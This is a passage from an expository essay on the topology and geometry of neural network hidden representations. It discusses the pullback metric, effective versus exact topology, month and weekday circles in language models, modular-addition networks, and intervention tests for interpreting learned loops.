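Pellegrino and Chadwick conclude that warping the representation is both necessary and sufficient for this task. The necessity result looks plausible, although the error with the penalty varied by as much as its average. The sufficiency result is weaker than it sounds. They describe the last network's recurrent weights as trained without any task information, but the training rewarded a ratio of 50 between the metric entries of the relevant and irrelevant inputs. Computing that ratio requires knowing which input is relevant in each context, which is a large part of the task.

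### A torus that training nearly folds

The half-circle network changes its geometry but keeps a clearly visible loop. The four-neuron XOR network that Brandon and colleagues trained is a harder case for the argument. Its inputs form a flat torus, and its weights on cos θ1 and cos θ2 ended up close to zero.

If we set those weights to exactly zero, neuron k computes tanh(u_k) with u_k = p_k sin θ1 + q_k sin θ2. The derivative of u_k with respect to θ1 is p_k cos θ1, so the entry of G for the first angle is

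G11 = cos²θ1 · Σ_k p_k² (1 − tanh² u_k)².

The factor cos²θ1 is 1 at the class boundaries (0 and 180 degrees) and 0 at the class centres (90 and 270 degrees). The layer therefore stretches the torus near the boundaries and compresses it near the centres, as Brandon and colleagues found. They describe this as turning each continuous angle into a nearly discrete value, on which later layers perform the logical operation.

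Networks trained on AND and OR also stretched their hidden layers near the boundaries of the individual angles, so this stretching can't be used to tell which logical operation a network performs. Only the metric computed from the output varied with the operation. With AND, for example, the correct output changes only at the edges of the quadrant where both angles lie in their upper half-circles.

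Brandon and colleagues also computed the Gaussian curvature of the hidden representation. Gaussian curvature is positive where a surface is shaped like part of a ball, negative where it is shaped like a saddle, and zero where a patch could be flattened without stretching. The curvature peaked near the class centres. They explain the peaks with a formula for the curvature when the cosine weights are exactly zero. The formula has cos⁴θ1 cos⁴θ2 in its denominator, so it appears to diverge there.

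The explanation needs a correction, because sharp peaks in curvature require cosine weights that are small but not zero. When the weights are exactly zero, the hidden representation is a smooth patch with coordinates sin θ1 and sin θ2 (as long as the weight vectors p and q are not parallel). Its curvature is finite because the numerator of the curvature formula contains the same factor as the denominator and cancels it. Similarly, an ellipsoid with half-axes 1, 1 and ε has a curvature of 1/ε² along its rim, but at ε = 0 it is a flat disc. Unless the peaks come from rounding errors, they indicate that the torus is still there, sharply creased but not flattened.

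To see what this does to the topology, ignore the tanh and suppose that the activation vectors are

(ε cos θ1, sin θ1, ε cos θ2, sin θ2),

with ε = 1 before training and ε = 0.01 after it. The hidden representation is exactly a torus in both cases. But after training, 60 and 120 degrees, which have the same sine, give activation vectors only 0.01 apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each coordinate, a large sample would show a torus before training and a filled square afterwards. The exact topology has survived, while the effective topology has changed through learning.

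The change depends on the task. Brandon and colleagues show that if the class boundaries lie at α and α + 180 degrees, the relevant quantity is sin(θ − α). An efficient network would therefore bring together angles that are mirror images across the new class centres. The Betti numbers of the square would be the same for every α, so finding α from the hidden layer would require looking at which inputs the network brings together.

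The near-fold also seems to help the network with new inputs. Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden neurons and held out a square patch of angle pairs. Networks with small initial weights (the "rich" regime) gave correct outputs on the held-out patch, while those with large initial weights (the "lazy" regime) did not. The rich networks again ignored the cosines. The lazy ones kept a roughly random mixture of all four input coordinates, which leaves the torus thick.

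Folding explains the difference well. If the activation vector depends only on the sines, a network that has learned the right answer for θ1 = 120 degrees gives the same answer for 60 degrees, which is also correct. A network with a thick torus has to learn the two cases separately. Effective topology would therefore predict which network generalises, but exact topology would not, because it can be the same in both. Brandon and colleagues also found that the rich networks were more robust to noise added to the input coordinates, though noise added to the angles themselves affected both kinds equally.

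Their analysis of a linear network trained on AND shows why the size of the initial weights matters. During training, its metric is approximately

G(t) ≈ ½ a(t)² C + G⊥, where C has rows (cos²θ1, cos θ1 cos θ2) and (cos θ1 cos θ2, cos²θ2).

The number a(t) measures how much of the task the network has learned, and G⊥ comes from the part of the starting weights that training doesn't change. The determinant of C is zero everywhere, so the first term alone would flatten the torus onto the interval covered by sin θ1 + sin θ2. The metric depends on the square of the weights, so making the starting weights ten times smaller makes G⊥ a hundred times smaller. The exact topology is preserved at any size of starting weights, but the smaller they are, the less noise it takes to hide it.

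The inheritance argument therefore shows that exact topology is uninformative about training in networks that meet the argument's conditions. It does not apply to effective topology, which persistent homology estimates in practice. The advice to study geometry still holds, because effective topology depends on distances and is a coarse summary of geometry.

But the pullback metric alone cannot detect a fold. For the map θ ↦ sin θ, √G = |cos θ|, which falls to zero at 90 degrees, where the output stops and turns back. If the output instead continued in the same direction at the same speeds, the metric would be identical. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the activation vectors of separate inputs, such as 60 and 120 degrees, which sin θ maps to the same value.

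### Neighbour graphs against distances

For Pellegrino and Chadwick, geometry has the advantage of varying continuously with the weights. This sensitivity is also a drawback, because two networks trained from different random seeds will differ in almost every distance even if they compute the same thing. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) asked whether a more topological description could filter out such differences without losing the important ones.

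Lin and Kriegeskorte start from a table of distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. They choose two thresholds, set every distance below the lower one to 0 and every distance above the upper one to 1, and scale the distances in between linearly. When the thresholds are zero and the largest distance, the table keeps the full geometry. When the thresholds are close together, the table shows little more than which stimuli are neighbours, which is what they mean by topology. This is a form of effective topology because it depends on a chosen distance scale.

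Lin and Kriegeskorte discard the extremes because they consider very small distances mostly noise and think two stimuli that are already easy to tell apart gain little from moving further apart. They tested this by trying to recognise a layer from its table. Ten image networks with the same architecture, each trained on CIFAR-10 from a different seed, processed the same 62 pictures. They compared each layer of one network with the layer averages of the other nine to find the closest match. Topological tables did about as well as geometric ones at low noise, but geometric ones did better once the noise added to the distances reached a standard deviation of 0.2. A similar test on brain scans from 24 people, with eight visual regions in place of the layers, found no significant difference between the two kinds of table (p = 0.434).

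Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological descriptions capture most of the information that distinguishes one layer or region from another, but should not replace geometric ones in general. Their result is good evidence that effective topology can be informative. Exact topology could not have identified any layer here, because 62 distinct activation vectors are 62 isolated points in every layer.

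The success may not be due to shape alone, however, because the tables also record which picture is which, and topology ignores that information. If seven pictures form a ring, swapping two of them changes the table but still leaves a ring. The layer test used only trained networks, so it doesn't establish that training produced the differences between layers.

Two of their examples show what each description can miss. In the first, the stimuli are striped patterns at every orientation, and the hidden representation would usually be a loop. A brain or network may represent orientations near horizontal and vertical more precisely than the rest, which makes the pullback metric G larger there but leaves the topology a circle. In the second, 40 points lie along a figure-eight curve, and a tiny shift determines whether the curve meets itself in the middle. This shift hardly changes the distance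 table, but it clearly changes the neighbour graph. It changes the shortest paths along the graph even more, because the crossing provides a shortcut between many pairs of points.

### Distances in a language model

Recent work on language models gives further reason to measure distances. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activation vectors at a late layer over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, then compared distances along the two curves. For contrast, they also measured straight-line distances between the activation averages. The correlations with distance along the output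 curve were:

| Questions about | Shape of both curves | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | loop | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | loop | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | open curve | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | open curve | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Topology can only distinguish the first two tasks from the last two. But the correlations are weaker evidence for geometry than they look. If neighbouring days are about equally far apart on both curves, the distance between two days along either curve depends almost entirely on how many days separate them, so the distances are almost certain to agree once the order is the same. Drawing the curves is also a choice, since the seven averages are isolated points.

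Wurgaft and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence. They replaced the model's activation vector with a series of points between two averages and recorded the output at each one. When the points followed the fitted curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between nonadjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single correct type of answer. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activation vectors that would produce natural outputs, and the path they found followed the curve. To steer the model this way, a researcher needs to know where the curve runs through activation space, not just that it is a loop.

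### What directions add

Like topology, the pullback metric leaves out directions in activation space and circuits, which are networks of connected concepts. In the Hacker News discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah reported more success with these than with topology. This is a judgement about which methods have helped researchers understand networks, and it doesn't contradict any theorem about topology. Olah also told another commenter that linear representations don't necessarily conflict with the manifold hypothesis. For example, the weekday loop is a curve, but two directions are enough to describe a circle.

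Rotating a hidden layer changes the direction of every concept in it but doesn't change the metric G. If R is the rotation matrix, the derivatives change from J to RJ, and (RJ)ᵀ(RJ) = JᵀRᵀRJ = JᵀJ = G. Pellegrino and Chadwick list a related limitation, which is that different architectures can produce the same metric, and whether such networks perform different computations is an open question.

Bending can also change which inputs the next layer can separate linearly, without changing the metric. Suppose t runs from 0 to 6, and one hidden layer represents it as (t, 0) while another represents it as (cos t, sin t). Both representations are topologically intervals, and both have G = 1 everywhere. A linear readout can separate the values between 2 and 4 from those on either side on the arc, where a straight line cuts off the middle section, but not on the straight segment.

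## When a loop or a torus in a hidden layer shows what was learned

Bending an interval into an arc changes what the next layer can compute from it but not its topology. If the input manifold M is compact and the network is continuous, the topology can change between the inputs and a hidden layer only if the network maps some distinct inputs to the same point. A loop that survives is much less informative about what was learned than such a change, since almost any wide network would preserve the loop.

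The glued inputs can reveal an invariance, meaning a change to the input that the network ignores. For example, if a network that predicts the height of a point on a wheel glues θ to 180° − θ, it ignores whether the point is on the left or the right. As with the nearly folded torus, finding the invariance requires checking which inputs meet, not just the Betti numbers.

The invariance may also be present before training. Pooling, a narrow layer or some random ReLU weights can map different inputs to the same point, so it helps to compare the trained network with an untrained copy.

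### Modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1 and must output a + b modulo n. If we place each number a at the angle θ_a = 2πa/n, the pairs lie on a flat torus and the answer θ_a + θ_b lies on a circle. Adding k to a and subtracting k from b doesn't change the answer, so the pairs with a given answer lie along a closed curve on the torus. Shrinking each such curve to a point turns the torus, with Betti numbers (1, 2, 1), into a circle, with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0).

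However, the raw inputs do not lie on a torus. They are usually one-hot encoded, so the number a becomes a list of n coordinates with a 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere. Any two distinct one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 40. Two different pairs of numbers are √2 apart if they share a number in the same position and 2 apart otherwise. With n = 59, the Vietoris–Rips complex at scales between those two distances has 58² = 3,364 independent loops and no void, whereas a torus has two loops and one void. So a network that places the numbers on a circle has learned to do so.

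Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, try to explain why this happens. They trained networks with n = 97, and found that both the embeddings (the vectors that the network learns for each number) and the output weights formed circles once they had reordered the numbers. Neural collapse would instead put the 97 classes at equal distances from one another, which takes 96 dimensions. Their explanation has three steps:

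1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden layer is always a combination of the output weight vectors. Once those vectors lie in a plane, the task pushes the representation only within that plane, and weight decay shrinks everything outside it.
2. Within a plane, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the output weights point in equally spaced directions.
3. The labels are sums, so embeddings that line up with these weights must be equally spaced on a circle too.

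Tan and colleagues calculate that the 96-dimensional arrangement improves the cross-entropy only by a bounded amount, while the circle reduces the regularisation penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of classes. A circle in a plane is therefore better once regularisation is strong enough. This comparison doesn't prove that training reaches a plane; the first two steps take that from experiments. Many networks also learn several circles at once.

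### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers with n = 59 and concluded that they use two different algorithms. Both start with the numbers on circles. In the "Clock" algorithm, attention multiplies coordinates of the two embeddings to obtain (cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b)), which is already the answer's position on a circle. In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network adds the two embeddings:

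(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b) = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

The sum of the points for a and b lies on a line through the origin at half the answer's angle, and later layers can recover the answer with operations like the absolute value, which ReLU can compute. But the sum's length depends on the difference between a and b, and it is zero when they are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the points for 1 and 7 sum to the origin, and so do the points for 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

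This is the projection of the torus onto a filled disc described earlier. Gluing (a, b) to (b, a) is harmless because addition has the same symmetry, but gluing all the opposite pairs together causes errors. No continuous function on the whole disc can give the right answers. On the rim, where a = b, the answer's angle is 2θ_a, so the answer goes around its circle twice for each trip around the rim. If the function were continuous on the whole disc, shrinking the rim to a point would also shrink this double loop to a point without leaving the circle of answers, which is impossible. The network can still succeed because 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite and the data leave a hole of radius 0.053 in the middle of the disc, which has radius 2.

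Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart mainly by two measures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to the two embeddings, and it was 99% in their typical Pizza network and 33% in their typical Clock network. Distance irrelevance is high when the score of the correct answer doesn't depend on a − b, and it was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network.

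Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined this claim using topology. They compared Zhong and colleagues' two kinds of transformer with two simpler networks, one that adds the embeddings (MLP-Add) and one that places them end to end (MLP-Concat). For each architecture, they trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 100 with three. They grouped neurons by frequency, the number of cycles a neuron's response completes as the input *a* runs through all 59 values. They passed all 59² = 3,481 input pairs through each network and applied persistent homology to each group of neurons in each layer.

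| Architecture | First hidden layer | Later hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | mostly disc (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle |
| Uniform attention ("Pizza") | mostly disc (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle |
| Trainable attention ("Clock") | mostly disc (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle, with fewer discs |
| MLP-Concat | torus (1, 2, 1) | circle (1, 1, 0) |

The output scores approximated a circle in all four, although the method sometimes classified them as a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of these discs by hand, and each was a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect. Using 250 nearest neighbours, as they did, makes such errors likely. In an ideal Pizza disc, the two innermost rings of points contain only 236 inputs, so the neighbours of a point beside the hole include points on the opposite side.

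Their explanation for the first layer is a formula for its neurons. Before the ReLU, each neuron computes approximately

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

with two phases φ_L and φ_R that the network learns. If the phases are equal in every neuron, expanding the cosines shows that the whole group depends only on cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b, which gives the disc. If they differ, the group generally depends on all four coordinates, which gives the torus.

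In MLP-Add the phases have to be equal, because the network adds the embeddings before any neuron receives them. An untrained MLP-Add also maps (a, b) and (b, a) to the same point, so a trained network's disc is not evidence that it learned that addition is commutative. With attention, the phases are nearly equal but vary, and by the same formula any such variation leaves an exact torus. The torus is very flat, with two directions carrying more than 99% of the variance in the examples that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plot, so the disc there is an effective topology.

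They conclude that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock representation does not arise naturally. The evidence about the first layer is strong. In 703 one-layer networks of each architecture, they recorded the pair (a, b) to which each neuron responds most. The statistical distance between the distributions of these pairs was about 0.03 for the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.29 between MLP-Concat and the other architectures.

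Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle, but this doesn't show that they use the same algorithm, because any network that adds correctly has to compute that map. Gradient symmetricity still separates the two kinds of transformer by 0.78 on the same type of distance, which they rate as a very strong difference in their table. Some neurons in the networks with trainable attention also respond directly to a + b, as the Clock algorithm would require. These networks seem instead to lie on a continuum, mostly near the Pizza end.

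Betti numbers also don't identify the frequency. In a group of neurons with frequency 17, the number after 0 on the circle is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. With frequency 21, it is 45. Both circles have Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), but the numbers 0 to 58 are in a different order on each.

### Loops made of finitely many words

The inputs to a language model are also separate tokens. Seven distinct activation vectors, one for each day of the week, have exact Betti numbers (7, 0, 0) however we arrange them. As with whole prompts, exact topology therefore can't explain why the days form a circle.

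The circle exists only at certain distance scales, like the loop of 12 sample points earlier. As one-hot vectors, the days of the week are all the same distance apart, so they form no loop at any scale. In an untrained embedding table, they are seven random vectors with thousands of coordinates, all nearly the same distance apart. A trained table may well contain a circle that deeper layers preserve, but that circle is a result of training.

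The order of the points is better evidence of learning than the loop itself. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and twelve months in about 20 million. A loop with the months in calendar order is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found such circles of weekdays and months in many, but not all, layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask when a representation should have the shape of the concept it represents. They treat a concept as a space of values with a distance between them, such as a circle of hues or a line of years. Their central hypothesis is that a continuous one-to-one map takes each value to a direction in activation space.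 If the space of values is compact, this map is a homeomorphism onto its image, by the same lemma we used for hidden layers.

We now apply the lemma to the concept instead of the inputs, so the architecture no longer guarantees that the lemma's premises hold. Continuity here means that similar hues get similar activation vectors, which a model has to learn. Modell and colleagues point out that for a concept with only m values, the result guarantees only m separate points.

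The hypothesis is therefore easier to test on concepts with many values. Modell and colleagues found that a commercial text-embedding model arranged colour names around a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and arranged the dates of the year in much the same way. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 formed an open curve. Distance from 1900, measured along a graph of nearest neighbours, had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the year. If the ends of the curve had met, the late 1990s would have been close to 1900. Modell and colleagues also showed that the weekday and month circles look simpler in two dimensions than they are, because the points rise and fall in a third.

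Some newer methods assume the topology. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looks for functions of a concept that a linear readout can predict from the activations, and builds a manifold from those functions. With data on 29,503 songs, films and books, the method found a curve for release dates in Llama 2 7B. But the functions were splines on the interval from 1950 to 2020, so the result had to be a continuous image of an interval. The fit is informative about how the curve bends, but not about whether time should be a line or a loop.

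### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the month circle to how often words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. They define

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

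which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that M_ij for two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves around the year, which come in pairs cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12) for month m. If months occur together less often as the gap between them grows, and the decline is smooth, the slowest pair of waves (k = 1) has the largest eigenvalue. The first two coordinates of month m are then proportional to (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)), so the months lie on a circle. The faster waves add ripples. The same theory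 predicts an open curve for years, which don't wrap around.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The number of months between two names explained 87% of the variation in M_ij. The predicted positions of the months matched the actual ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. In the second plane (k = 2), the months go around twice a year, so the theory predicts that January and July coincide there. A plot of that plane alone would show gluing that is absent from the full representation.

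They also re-examined earlier work that had found the names of stars and other celestial objects arranged on a sphere inside language models. In five of seven models, they found the waves that a sphere supports at several frequencies, and they concluded that the representation is not a sphere. This corrects only its geometry, because the slowest waves on a sphere are the three coordinates of each point, and adding faster ones bends the sphere without gluing any of its points together.

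The month circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues removed all month–month entries from the matrix for English Wikipedia, and in 1,000-dimensional embeddings the months (excluding May, which has other meanings) still lay on a circle in the right order. This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, occurs near "December" more than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

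Karkada and colleagues proved these results for simple word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the measured shapes match the predictions. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) warns that separate features can also form a ring because of how they correlate, even when no single feature has a continuous angle. The paper recommends checking whether the ring reflects which features are active together.

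### A circle that the model does not add with

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition, and only then converting 14 to February. It doesn't get the answer by rotating around a circle of months, as a model that has such a circle could.

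The main evidence comes from transplanting activations between prompts. Putting the relevant part of the layer-18 activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Putting activations from the months question into the addition prompt made it output 14. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though both mean September. A model that had added by rotating around a twelve-month circle would have represented these two sums identically. The transplants did not always work, but those from months to numbers gave the predicted sum (or that sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases.

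The month circle was present throughout at the position of the word "August". At the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues could reliably detect a circle only from about layers 22 to 25. The addition also uses loops, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12.

This fits with the steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. They moved activations along the same model's weekday and month loops, and its answers changed in calendar order. They intervened at layer 28, after the answer's circle had formed. The model can therefore use a loop to express an answer it computed in another way.

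### Four explanations for one loop

Suppose a network has processed 365 inputs, one for each day of a year, and persistent homology finds a long-lived loop in a hidden layer. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of test results:

| Explanation | Do the inputs form a loop? | Does an untrained copy have the loop? | Do distant inputs meet? | Does moving along the loop change the output in order? |
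|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the inputs | yes | usually | no | if later layers use it |
| Created by gluing | no | only if the architecture or random weights cause it | yes | if later layers use it |
| Learned from data statistics | no | no | no | if later layers use it |
| Artefact of measurement | not necessarily | possibly | no | no |

More than one explanation can apply to the same kind of network. In modular addition, networks learn the circle of numbers, MLP-Concat inherits the torus of pairs from two such circles, and gluing produces the circle of answers. The opposite artefact occurs when a real loop goes undetected, as when persistent homology missed the small hole.

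We can examine the inputs' topology to test whether a hidden layer inherited a loop from them. If the inputs are photographs of the same garden at noon each day, they probably form a loop already, because 31 December looks much like 1 January. We can check by applying persistent homology to the photographs. If the inputs are day numbers from 1 to 365, they lie on an open line, so a loop in the hidden layer must have another source.

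Comparison with an untrained network shows whether the loop required learning, so it is the main test of whether the loop comes from data statistics. A wide untrained network would usually keep the loop of photographs. Written dates need more care because "1 January" and "2 January" share a word, so even an untrained language model may place them close together. But nothing in that model places February next to January, so if the order of the months appears only after training, it is learned. Attributing the order to particular statistics would require retraining the model on altered text, and Karkada and colleagues' experiment shows that removing sentences that mention two months might not be enough.

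We can test for gluing by **searching for identified inputs**. Suppose a network receives the day number and has to predict day length and average temperature. Temperature lags behind day length by several weeks, so together they trace a loop over the year, and the network has to bring day 365 next to day 1. We can compare the distance between the activation vectors for those two days with the typical distance between vectors for consecutive days. Wurgaft and colleagues found a real example in a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position varies over an interval, but the activation vectors trace a closed curve because the network places the two ends of the track next to each other.

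Placing two points next to each other doesn't glue them. In the earlier example of the interval glued into a triangle, even a tiny gap would leave the exact topology of an interval. Exact gluing almost never happens in language models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, and the smallest distance between the representations of two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. So one has to look for inputs whose representations are unusually close rather than identical.

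**An intervention along the loop** tests whether the loop is an artefact by checking whether the rest of the network responds to it. Fresh samples and shuffled labels can rule out some accidents of measurement, but they can't show this response. We replace the activation vector with successive points along the loop and record the output. The most useful stretch is the one that closes the loop, which for a loop of dates runs from late December to early January. If a researcher has joined the ends of an open curve by fitting a closed one, points on the added stretch will probably give disordered or unnatural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far a model's outputs differed from its natural ones during steering. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the fitted loop and 0.93 along straight lines.

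A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Later layers may not use the loop, particularly if it is inherited, or the researcher may have intervened in the wrong place. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle is present at the word "August" in layer 18, but by then the information needed for the addition has moved to the end of the prompt.
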